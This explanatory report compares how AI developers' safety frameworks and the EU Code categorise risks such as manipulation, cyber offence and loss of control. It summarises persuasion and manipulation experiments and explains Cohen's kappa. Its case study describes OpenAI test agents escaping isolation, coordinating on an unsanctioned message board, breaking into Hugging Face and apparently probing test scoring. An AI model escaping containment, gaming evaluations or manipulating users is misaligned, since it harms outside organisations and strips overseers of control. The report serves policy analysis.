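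Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to move his savings into a particular fund. If it shows him the fees and past returns and tells him that the fund's owner pays for its advice, that is rational persuasion. If it falsely tells him the offer closes tonight, that is deception. If it dwells on how ashamed his children would be of a poor father, that is manipulation, even without a false statement. If the fund's owner runs 5,000 fake accounts to convince the public that state pensions are about to collapse, that is an influence operation, even if some of the posts are accurate.

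People disagree about whether a given case of persuasion is harmful. If a chatbot talks a million people out of supporting a new tax, for example, the tax's opponents will consider that public education. By contrast, a chemist can establish whether a flask contains a nerve agent, and although people may argue about why its owner has it, nobody disputes that releasing it on a train would harm the passengers.

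The method alone doesn't always show whether influence is manipulative. A doctor who shows a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung uses fear, but the photograph is true and relevant. Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, and acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence. Google's descriptions also differ. Google DeepMind (2026) describes harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices, whereas Akbulut and colleagues argue that it wrongs people even when the choice turns out well. A chatbot that used invented statistics to frighten a woman into a useful cancer screening would fit only the second description.

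### How the lists parted

OpenAI made persuasion one of its four categories in 2023 and removed it in April 2025, without specifying which of its criteria for tracked categories persuasion failed. That persuasion is hard to measure can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also couldn't test properly for nuclear weapons, yet at least kept them in the framework as a research category. Perhaps OpenAI considered propaganda too old to count as a "net new" risk, or thought that people who had been persuaded could change their minds again. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised to deal with persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

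In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the decision. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said it ignored context, because persuasion may be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, whose organisation TrueMedia offers tools against AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies lowering the priority of risks just as their models came closer to posing them. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named defended OpenAI, arguing that manipulation is hard to test for before release and more ambiguous than weapons or hacking, so terms of service are a reasonable way to handle it.

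Radsch's point is a good reason to protect children who use chatbots, but it doesn't show that persuasion causes the sudden, enormous harm that OpenAI's framework is meant to address. Bogen's objection is harder to answer because it applies however severe the risk is. If a company can drop a category when its models get close to a threshold, the threshold provides little protection. There is no public evidence that OpenAI dropped persuasion for that reason. But its replacement measures have an obvious gap, because a rule against political campaigning restricts users and does nothing about a model that manipulates people without being asked.

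Manipulation stayed on the compulsory list in every version of the EU Code. It fits the AI Act's definition of systemic risk better than OpenAI's criteria, because the Act's definition includes harm to society as a whole and doesn't require the harm to be sudden. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the mention of democratic processes but called the wording abstract. It wanted the Code to name concrete threats, such as synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. A list of specific threats would soon be out of date, but the criticism seems fair. In 2026 a taskforce of signatories was still discussing what a realistic manipulation scenario looks like, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

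Google added a critical level for manipulation in September 2025. Flynn and colleagues explained that the level built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people, so Google had at least the beginnings of a way to measure manipulation. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm is expected to result. Google recommends fairly moderate protection against theft for such a model, because the harm would come more slowly than harm from other critical capabilities and society could defend itself.

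That reasoning may also help explain why the Forum left manipulation out. The Forum looks for harm that could be instantaneous or irreversible, and a gradual change in public opinion is arguably neither. Timing probably mattered too, because the Forum's June 2025 report came after OpenAI had dropped persuasion and before Google had added manipulation.

### Who is manipulated, how, and with what result?

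OpenAI brought the category back in name in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. Separately from the Code, Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban has a high threshold but applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

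| Definition | Target | Means | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, used strategically | Distorted beliefs or behaviour |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Not stated, but the examples concern public opinion and democracy | Strategic distortion, including coordinated campaigns | Distorted behaviour |
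| Google, critical level | People who interact with the model in "identified high stakes contexts" | "Manipulative capabilities" | Substantial change in beliefs and behaviour, with severe expected harm |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Anyone | Getting round a person's reasoning | None required |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Anyone | Manipulative techniques or exploiting vulnerabilities | Significant harm, actual or likely |

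OpenAI's definition closely follows the one in the EU's Code but leaves out beliefs. A campaign that convinced half a country of a falsehood without changing how anyone voted would fit the Code's definition better than OpenAI's, although OpenAI's examples include manipulating public opinion.

Two invented cases show how much the differences matter. In one, a retired man talks to a companion chatbot every evening. Its developer trained it to keep people talking, and over eight months it convinces him that his daughter only wants his money. He stops seeing her and changes his will. In the other, consultants for a political party use a model to write to four million voters from thousands of fake accounts, tailoring each message to its reader. Some messages are accurate, but others give the wrong election date.

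| Definition | The companion chatbot | The election campaign |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Not for one ordinary user; possibly if it does this to many people | Yes |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Probably not, because nobody is running a campaign | Yes |
| Google, critical level | Not for one user; possibly if it does this to many in an identified context | Only if voters interact with the model and the expected harm is severe |
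| Akbulut and colleagues | Yes, if it got round his reasoning | Yes for the false messages; debatable for the accurate ones |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Possibly, if the harm to him is significant | Possibly, if voters suffer significant harm |

The Code might not cover the chatbot even if it affected a million people the same way, because it requires the distortion to be "strategic". The developer planned to hold users' attention and may never have thought about their families. Article 5 handles this case better because it doesn't require intent.

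Google's wording has a different gap. It refers to changes "over the course of interactions with the model", which covers a voter who argues with a chatbot for an hour but doesn't clearly cover one who only reads a post that a consultant generated with the model.

### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They released the preprint in June and have since revised it.

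In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with either a person or an AI model, without being told which, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues by vote, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The "selected laypeople" were the best of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament.

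| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

All four leads were statistically significant. Of the people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

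The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups in the experiments, that number strongly predicted how far people's views moved.

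In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to canvassers from a fundraising firm gave 6.6 pence more, and those who had talked to an AI model gave 21.3 pence more.

This is good evidence that models can persuade strangers in a text conversation better than very good human persuaders can. It is weaker evidence about manipulation, because the researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, which sounds like rational persuasion, and few people would call a small donation to a children's charity harmful.

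However, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when a partner was making false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much they felt the partner had lied or made things up. Factual claims that people can't check may look like an appeal to reason while giving them little chance to use it. Since the models' accuracy varied widely, the measured effect probably mixes rational persuasion with something worse, and the experiment can't separate them.

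The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to cause lasting change, but an election campaign needs its effect to last only until polling day. A companion chatbot can also renew its effect every evening, which these experiments did not test.

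### Google's test of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure manipulation itself. Their nine studies covered public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or risking part of a bonus.

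The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques. In the other, they gave it no such instruction and told it not to deceive anyone. Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight "manipulative cues", including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency.

When the researchers asked for manipulation, 30.3% of responses contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. The two versions often changed people's minds about equally. In the policy studies, both did better than the cards, with no significant difference between them. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, but these correlations don't show that the appeals caused this.

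A developer therefore can't use one measurement in place of the other. Counting cues shows how often a model tries to manipulate people, but not whether it succeeds. Counting changed minds doesn't separate manipulation from honest argument, so Akbulut and colleagues call that measure "persuasive efficacy." The 8.8% may also be too low, because they define rational persuasion as open about its aim, and the model hid its aim throughout, even in responses with no cues.

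The results also varied too much for one overall score to mean much. The model was most effective on investment and least effective on health, where the version without manipulation instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing opinions. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The researchers could not ethically cause serious harm, so they invented the funds and supplements and kept the sums small. Extrapolating from this setup to the "severe scale" in Google's threshold would take a lot of guesswork.

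### Test before release, or monitor afterwards?

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets risk tiers for its other three categories but not for harmful manipulation. OpenAI doesn't yet estimate the probability or severity of manipulation, and says it is in the early stages of developing an approach. It thinks monitoring models after release may suit these risks better than testing them beforehand. The framework almost certainly includes manipulation because of the EU, since California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention it.

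The Code requires tiers for this risk too, so OpenAI appears not to meet that requirement. But the document is a public summary, and the company may have told the AI Office more.

OpenAI's argument is strongest for influence operations. If a campaign reaches *n* people and moves each by an average of *d* points, its total effect is

$$n \times d$$

A model that moves 1,000 people by 13 points each produces a total shift of 13,000 points, while a less persuasive model that moves a million people by one point each produces a shift of 1,000,000. A test before release can estimate how far the model moves each person (*d*), but the number of people it moves (*n*) depends on the operator's money, accounts and access to an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness for mass influence.

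The argument is weaker for the companion chatbot. Its effect depends on how the model behaves in long conversations, which evaluators can at least begin to test. Monitoring also requires deciding what counts as manipulation, the same decision that makes testing difficult. And it can come too late. If OpenAI discovers the fake accounts three days after the election, it can close them but can't undo any effect they had on the vote. In July 2026 the EU's AI Office discussed using information from real-world use to complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Using both seems better than choosing one.

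The debating experiment also suggests a precaution that doesn't require agreement on what manipulation is. A company could make its models' replies shorter and slower in political conversations, which would change an affordance but not the capability. But users who wanted a thorough answer would be worse off. The slowed-down model was also still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and unlike the debater, it could talk to millions of people at once.

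## How do the developers' category lists compare today?

OpenAI treats manipulation as one of the gravest risks in one of its two frameworks and omits it from the other. Anthropic also has two lists, and only one includes cyber offence. The crosswalk below, a table that matches terms across vocabularies, therefore gives each framework its own row.

Quotation marks show a framework's own wording. "Absent" means that it has no such category, while a dash leaves the question open.

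| Framework | CBRN | Cyber offence | Autonomy and loss of control | AI research automation | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | "Non-novel" and "novel chemical/biological weapons production" | Absent | "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" | "Automated R&D in key domains" | Absent |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear threats" | "Cyber offense" | "AI sabotage and loss of control" | – | – |
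| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | "Biological and Chemical"; "Nuclear and Radiological" for research only | "Cybersecurity" | Four research categories, such as "Long-range Autonomy" | "AI Self-improvement" | Absent |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | "CBRN" | "Cyber offense" | "Loss of control" | Only as a cause of loss of control | "Harmful manipulation" |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | "CBRN" | "Cyber" | "Misalignment", in one domain with ML R&D | "Machine learning R&D", in one domain with misalignment | "Harmful manipulation" |
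| Meta (2025 and 2026 surveys) | Chemical and biological | Included | – | – | – |
| Microsoft (2025 and 2026 surveys) | CBRN | Included | – | – | – |
| Amazon (2025 and 2026 surveys) | CBRN | Included | – | – | – |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 Model Card (2026) | – | – | "Loss of Control Risk" | – | – |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Only as a source of risk | Harmful manipulation |
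| Frontier Model Forum (June 2025) | CBRN threats | Advanced cyber threats | "Advanced autonomous behavior" | Part of "advanced autonomous behavior" | Absent |

The entries for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon come from the Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 survey of biological thresholds and its February 2026 survey of cyber risks, so the companies may have changed their wording since. The Forum found that each member covered at least two of its three domains, but weapons and hacking already make two, so this doesn't show whether these companies have a category for autonomy. xAI's row comes from a report on one model, and the report's headings may differ from those in the company's framework.

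Anthropic's lack of a cyber category is the most surprising gap. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists recent changes to the policy, including new thresholds for automated research and novel weapons, but doesn't mention a new one for cyber.

A company may cover a category missing from its framework in other policies. OpenAI moved persuasion to its rules on model behaviour and misuse, and Anthropic covers lesser harms in its usage policy. But a category outside the framework has no threshold that could delay a release. Google is the most explicit about this, as it considers a model acceptable for further development and release if the model reaches none of the framework's capability levels. If a model were extraordinarily good at talking people out of their savings, Google would have to compare this ability with its manipulation level. Without that level, the model could pass without anyone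 considering the ability. Google says it keeps looking for further domains.

### Has OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework?

OpenAI appears not to have published the new version of its framework yet, so version 2, from April 2025, still seems to be in force in December 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. According to Constantin, OpenAI thought that the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted its systems. But OpenAI still used the existing framework to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical two weeks later, and again for GPT-6 Cyber in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a detailed account of the company's process dated 18 November, doesn't announce a new edition.

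OpenAI's rewrite might not change the categories much. In August, OpenAI said the new version would bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, which concerns safeguards more than the list of dangers. The November account sorts safeguards by whether a model is in research, used by employees, or released to customers. A model that is good at hacking would stay in the same risk category throughout, but OpenAI would rely more on isolating it during training and more on its alignment after release.

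### Names for levels

Developers also use similar words for different kinds of level.

| Name | Who uses it | What it marks | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Capability Level | Google | The minimum abilities a model needs to cause or enable severe harm | Capability |
| Tracked Capability Level | Google | Lesser abilities that could lead to significant harm | Capability |
| Alert threshold | Google | Evidence that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment | Early warning |
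| High | OpenAI | Abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm | Capability |
| Critical | OpenAI | Abilities that create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent | Capability |
| Tiers 1 to 3 | OpenAI | Bands of ability, starting with models that may add little to public sources | Capability |
| Systemic risk tier | EU Code | A measurable level that each company defines | Mostly capability |
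| Capability or usage threshold | Anthropic | Abilities, sometimes combined with how people use the model | Capability, or capability and affordance |
| ASL-3 | Anthropic | A set of protections | Safeguards |

Google's tracked and critical levels, OpenAI's High and Critical, and Anthropic's two weapons thresholds are comparable in kind because each describes what a model can do before safeguards reduce the danger. OpenAI's tiers also describe ability, but a model in tier 1 for CBRN may offer only a "minimal advantage" over a search engine, so a report that a model had reached tier 1 could be reassuring.

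The word "critical" is the easiest to misread, because Google and OpenAI could agree completely about a model and still label it differently. If a model helped novices make a known biological weapon, Google might call it critical because severe harm had become likely enough. OpenAI would call the same model High, because it uses "Critical" for new kinds of threat. High is also not equivalent to Google's tracked level, which covers harm that is significant but not severe.

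Anthropic used to organise its policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The current policy instead calls for a strong argument that a model is safe at each threshold. "ASL-3" is still the name of a set of protections, including filters and controls against theft. A company could apply these protections to a model that didn't need them, so the label alone doesn't show what a model can do.

### Two vocabularies in one company

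When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The new framework applies parts of that approach to the company's legal duties. It uses the EU Code's four headings, and its definitions of CBRN and cyber offence follow the Code's almost word for word. Its definition of loss of control also includes Californian wording.

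OpenAI explains that its voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently from its legal one and doesn't depend on the law's computing-power thresholds. The legal framework covers models OpenAI has released, but it covers models used inside the company only in some cases, and only for the risk that they evade oversight. The voluntary framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

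Anthropic similarly says, in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy, that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions in separate compliance documents, to keep the policy focused on the risks it considers most important. As a result, it has three names for closely related risks. The policy refers to "misaligned AI systems", the compliance framework refers to "AI sabotage and loss of control", and Anthropic's August risk report puts misalignment under "Autonomy threat model 1".

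Google has a single main framework but still uses different terms in different documents. The Gemini 4 Argon report has a chapter titled "Loss of Control", and someone who searched the framework for that phrase might wrongly conclude that Google had no rules on the subject.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, objects to Anthropic's version of this practice. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on use inside the company. The objection is serious if the most dangerous models are used internally for months before release.

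The best argument for having two documents is that a company might promise less in a single one. If California could enforce every sentence of a voluntary policy, the company's lawyers would have a reason to remove anything the law didn't require. With separate documents, a company can go further than the law requires and revise its ideas quickly. But its most ambitious promises may then be unenforceable, and it can weaken the voluntary policy while still meeting its legal duties.

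### Convergence or translation?

More companies are using the EU's four headings, perhaps because they are coming to agree on the dangers, or perhaps only because they are restating their existing lists in terms regulators use. If they are coming to agree, the shared headings should change what they test and where they set thresholds.

OpenAI's treatment of cyber offence and CBRN looks like translation, because the higher tiers mostly repeat the levels in its Preparedness Framework. Loss of control also shows how much a translation can lose. The tiers under that heading draw on abilities from five of OpenAI's other categories:

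- AI Self-improvement
- Long-range Autonomy
- Autonomous Replication and Adaptation
- Sandbagging
- Undermining Safeguards

Underperforming on instruction appears in tier 1 for loss of control, evading monitoring in tier 2, and gathering resources against active countermeasures in tier 3. If OpenAI told a regulator only that a model was in tier 2 for loss of control, the regulator couldn't tell which ability had put it there. The Preparedness Framework is more informative in this respect, although four of the five categories have no thresholds.

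That last point is also the best evidence of some convergence. OpenAI had no levels for stealth until it wrote its legal framework, and now it has three, though it calls most of them exploratory. A company that has to fill in a heading may discover that it has never decided what would be dangerous. For manipulation, however, OpenAI adopted the heading without setting any levels.

METR's sample framework already uses the EU's four headings, so newer developers that start from it could build their tests around the EU's list and may not need to translate between that list and their own. OpenAI and Anthropic have to reconcile the EU's list with categories their teams have used for years.

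Common safety standards wouldn't necessarily follow any of these lists. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI propose a starting point for shared standards and argue for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Such a limit would concern the overall gap between people and machines, which doesn't fit neatly in any column of the crosswalk.

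### One break-in, several categories

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Axios distinguishes the unreleased model from Astra.

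OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and says that on 20 July the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Nolan reported that OpenAI first said the models wanted to steal the test's answers, but METR thought they seemed more interested in how the scoring worked.

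The definitions would probably classify the break-in as follows, leaving aside how much harm it did:

| Vocabulary | Likely category | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Cybersecurity, plus research categories such as Long-range Autonomy and Undermining Safeguards | The agents found a new flaw, worked for a long time and escaped their restrictions |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Loss of control, and perhaps cyber offence | The agents evaded their developer's controls |
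| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Perhaps none | No cyber category, and "misaligned AI systems" concerns sabotage that makes a global catastrophe likelier |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Cyber offence, or AI sabotage and loss of control | Whether one starts from the attack or the escape |
| Google | Machine learning R&D and misalignment | Google classes cyber as misuse by "threat actors", and nobody was misusing the models |
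| EU Code | Cyber offence, loss of control or both | Whether the attack was large-scale and sophisticated, and whether OpenAI could reliably stop the agents |
| Frontier Model Forum | Advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour | The agents attacked a company against their developer's intentions |

The EU's definition of loss of control is hard to apply here because OpenAI didn't know for about a week that its agents were responsible. It might have had the ability to stop them throughout that time, but it couldn't use that ability until it had identified them as the attacker.

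**Cyber offence.** If the break-in counts mainly as evidence of hacking ability, it raises the question of whether the models had reached OpenAI's Critical level. Calvin told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it had. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that it requires exploits "of all severity levels", which the attack may not have shown. A model can also reach Critical by carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. The agents seem to have gone further in one respect, since nobody had given them the goal of attacking Hugging Face. It is less clear that their strategy was novel or that their target was hardened.

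A Critical rating would have required OpenAI to halt further development. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating, and in September it described Astra as the first model at that level. It did pause some work after the break-in, including two weeks of reinforcement learning on models it intended to release. But it continued smaller-scale training, so this wasn't a full halt.

If the main problem was loss of control, meaning that the agents acted against their developer's wishes, the question is whether OpenAI had adequate safeguards against misalignment. The Preparedness Framework requires these for large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High for cybersecurity, as Sol was. In February, OpenAI had argued that the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy. The framework mentions that combination in describing the risk, but not in its list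 of required safeguards. Johnson argued that the agents in July plainly had long-range autonomy, so the requirement would apply even under OpenAI's narrower reading.

OpenAI might still say that a test isn't a deployment. Its November account uses "internal deployment" for employees' practical work and puts testing in the research stage. Under that definition, the safeguard might not have applied to 1,200 agents in a test environment, however autonomous they were. The same distinction could put the unreleased model outside the company's legal framework.

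The break-in was also a failure of containment, and much of OpenAI's response treated it as one. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation of its test environments and added monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. These repairs are sensible, but a company that fixed only its containment could leave the model's rating and training unchanged. OpenAI also began requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

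Anthropic faced a similar choice after its models broke into outside organisations during tests. According to Calvin's list of criticisms in thezvi's post, Anthropic blamed the incidents on misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, in a letter to Congress, but later retreated from that position. Both explanations can be true, since a badly configured test may give a model the opportunity to attack without explaining why the model took it.

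The classification can also affect reporting. OpenAI has one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents, and this break-in could fall under both. California's rule requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes an injury, but they must report some kinds of deception even if no one is hurt. OpenAI's duty to report the break-in could therefore depend on whether the agents deceived the company or only escaped its control.

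## Can a taxonomy be tested?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face counts as cyber offence, loss of control or both, depending on the vocabulary, and may fit no category in Anthropic's voluntary policy. Much of this disagreement comes from differences between the definitions. But two people can also classify the same case differently under the same definition, and statisticians have a standard way to measure how often that happens.

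A good classification of dangers should do five things:

- Cover the known cases, so that an event like the break-in has a place other than "miscellaneous".
- Keep its classes apart, so that few cases fit two of them equally well.
- Lead different people to sort the same case the same way.
- Stay stable between versions. Anyone who wants to follow Google's work on autonomy since 2024 has to know the four names it has gone by.
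- Match something measurable, since nobody can confirm that a model has crossed a threshold without a test.

It is hard to do all five at once. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reviewed existing taxonomies of AI risk and found that many were comprehensive but had overlapping categories, while others were compact but left risks out. Few explained how they would be revised. Being measurable can also conflict with being complete. For example, OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear weapons as a risk partly because it couldn't test for it properly.

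### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two officials independently sort 100 incidents into cyber offence and loss of control.

| | Official B: cyber offence | Official B: loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A: cyber offence | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Official A: loss of control | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 70 incidents, which sounds respectable, but they would have agreed on many of them by luck. Each official chose cyber offence 55% of the time. If they had chosen at random in those proportions, both would have said cyber offence in 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of cases and loss of control in 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%, so they would have agreed 50.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

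$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.70 - 0.505}{1 - 0.505} \approx 0.39$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The officials achieved about 39% of the possible agreement beyond chance. This is only "fair" on a widely used scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, though the scale's cut-offs are conventions.

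Both officials would report totals of 55 cases of cyber offence and 45 of loss of control, so a minister who compared their reports would miss the problem and think the officials agreed completely.

Kappa can seem too low when one category is rare. If the officials both said cyber offence for 90 of 100 incidents and disagreed on the other ten, with each choosing loss of control for five, they would agree 90% of the time. But chance agreement would be 90.5%, so kappa would be slightly below zero. The low score is reasonable because they never agreed on a case of loss of control.

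A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are useful, either. If both officials believed that only people can commit cyber offences, they might agree perfectly and still omit every attack by an unsupervised agent from the cyber statistics.

### Three attempts at a common list

Psychologists use the phrase "jingle-jangle fallacies" for giving different things the same name, or the same thing different names. Slattery and colleagues found these fallacies in lists of AI risks. "Privacy", for instance, can mean that a model shouldn't leak personal details from its training data, or that people should be free from government surveillance.

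Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland built a database of AI risks. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The researchers started with an existing taxonomy of risks from language models, tried to fit the collected risks into it, and changed the categories until the relevant ones fitted. The resulting taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and they could place 87% of the entries in it. Most of the documents were far from complete, covering eight of the 24 subdomains on average.

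In a trial, two of the researchers agreed on whether to include 21 of 23 papers. They didn't check agreement on the categories. A single reviewer sorted each risk, consulting the team when necessary, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't formally tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) bases its taxonomy on eight government policies from the EU, the US and China and 16 company policies, instead of on research papers. Its researchers read the policies line by line, without help from language models, and extracted 314 specific risks. They grouped these into 45 categories, then into 16 broader ones, and finally into four. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) turns the taxonomy into a safety benchmark.

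The researchers left out safety frameworks such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's because they wanted to compare what companies forbid users to do with what governments prohibit. Their taxonomy therefore has little on the dangers that the frameworks cover. It also shows that policies can share a heading but cover different things under it. Every company's policy mentioned harassment, but none covered more than six of the 11 kinds that the researchers found across all the policies.

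MLCommons designed its 12 hazard categories for testing chatbots. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an early version. The developers tried to make the categories mutually exclusive and refined them by writing test questions. Writing questions is an easy way to find a bad definition, because people who can't agree on a question's category will probably disagree about real cases too.

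By version 1.0, the developers had accepted that one response could violate several categories (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). Human annotators decide only whether a response is unacceptable under any category, not which one. This avoids many arguments about where one category ends and another begins, but it means the annotators' judgements can't show whether different people would put the same harmful response in the same category.

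| | CBRN | Cyber offence | Autonomy | Manipulation | Agreement between raters on categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Shares a subdomain with cyberattacks | Shares a subdomain with weapons | Split between AI "pursuing its own goals" and "dangerous capabilities" | Split between influence at scale, targeted manipulation and "dangerous capabilities" | Not formally tested with outsiders |
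| *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* | Not one of the 16 broader categories | "Security Risks" | "Autonomous Unsafe Operation of Systems" | "Manipulation", separate from "Deception" | None reported in the method section |
| Ghosh and colleagues | "Indiscriminate Weapons", which also covers powerful explosives | An example under "Nonviolent Crimes" | Absent | Absent | Annotators don't choose a category |

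None of the three would make it easy to count cases under the EU Code's four headings. In the MIT database, the total for the subdomain on cyberattacks and weapons doesn't separate entries on hacking from those on nerve agents, so one would have to check the individual entries. The subdomain for dangerous capabilities also includes weapons, hacking and persuasion, so a model's skill at hacking could be filed there and a criminal's use of that skill elsewhere.

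The Hugging Face break-in would also fit poorly in all three. In the MIT database, it could come under AI pursuing its own goals or under dangerous capabilities. AIR 2024 lists attacks on computer systems separately from unsafe autonomous operation, and the break-in could go under either. AILuminate's test couldn't have produced such an event, because it examines one question and answer at a time.

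### Do the categories have tests?

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) reviewed tests for the four specified risks in the EU Code. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, but the study doesn't represent the Commission's position. Vanschoren called testing for cyber offence "quite mature" and said that several efforts to test for CBRN risks were under way. Tests for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage.

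Some of the examples don't match their category well. One test of manipulation measures whether an AI model can persuade another AI model to hand over money, which may be a poor guide to how the first model would affect a person. For loss of control, Vanschoren cites METR's time horizon, which measures how autonomous an agent is but not whether it obeys.

Vanschoren's study is a narrative review based on the Code's third draft, so it gives an expert's impression of the field and doesn't count the tests for each risk. It recommends public incentives for building safety benchmarks, and Vanschoren is one of the three chairs of the group that developed AILuminate.

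In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) classified 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by which of the Code's capabilities and propensities each one tests. Leading developers commonly report results on most of the six benchmarks. The set includes MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and BBQ, which tests for social bias.

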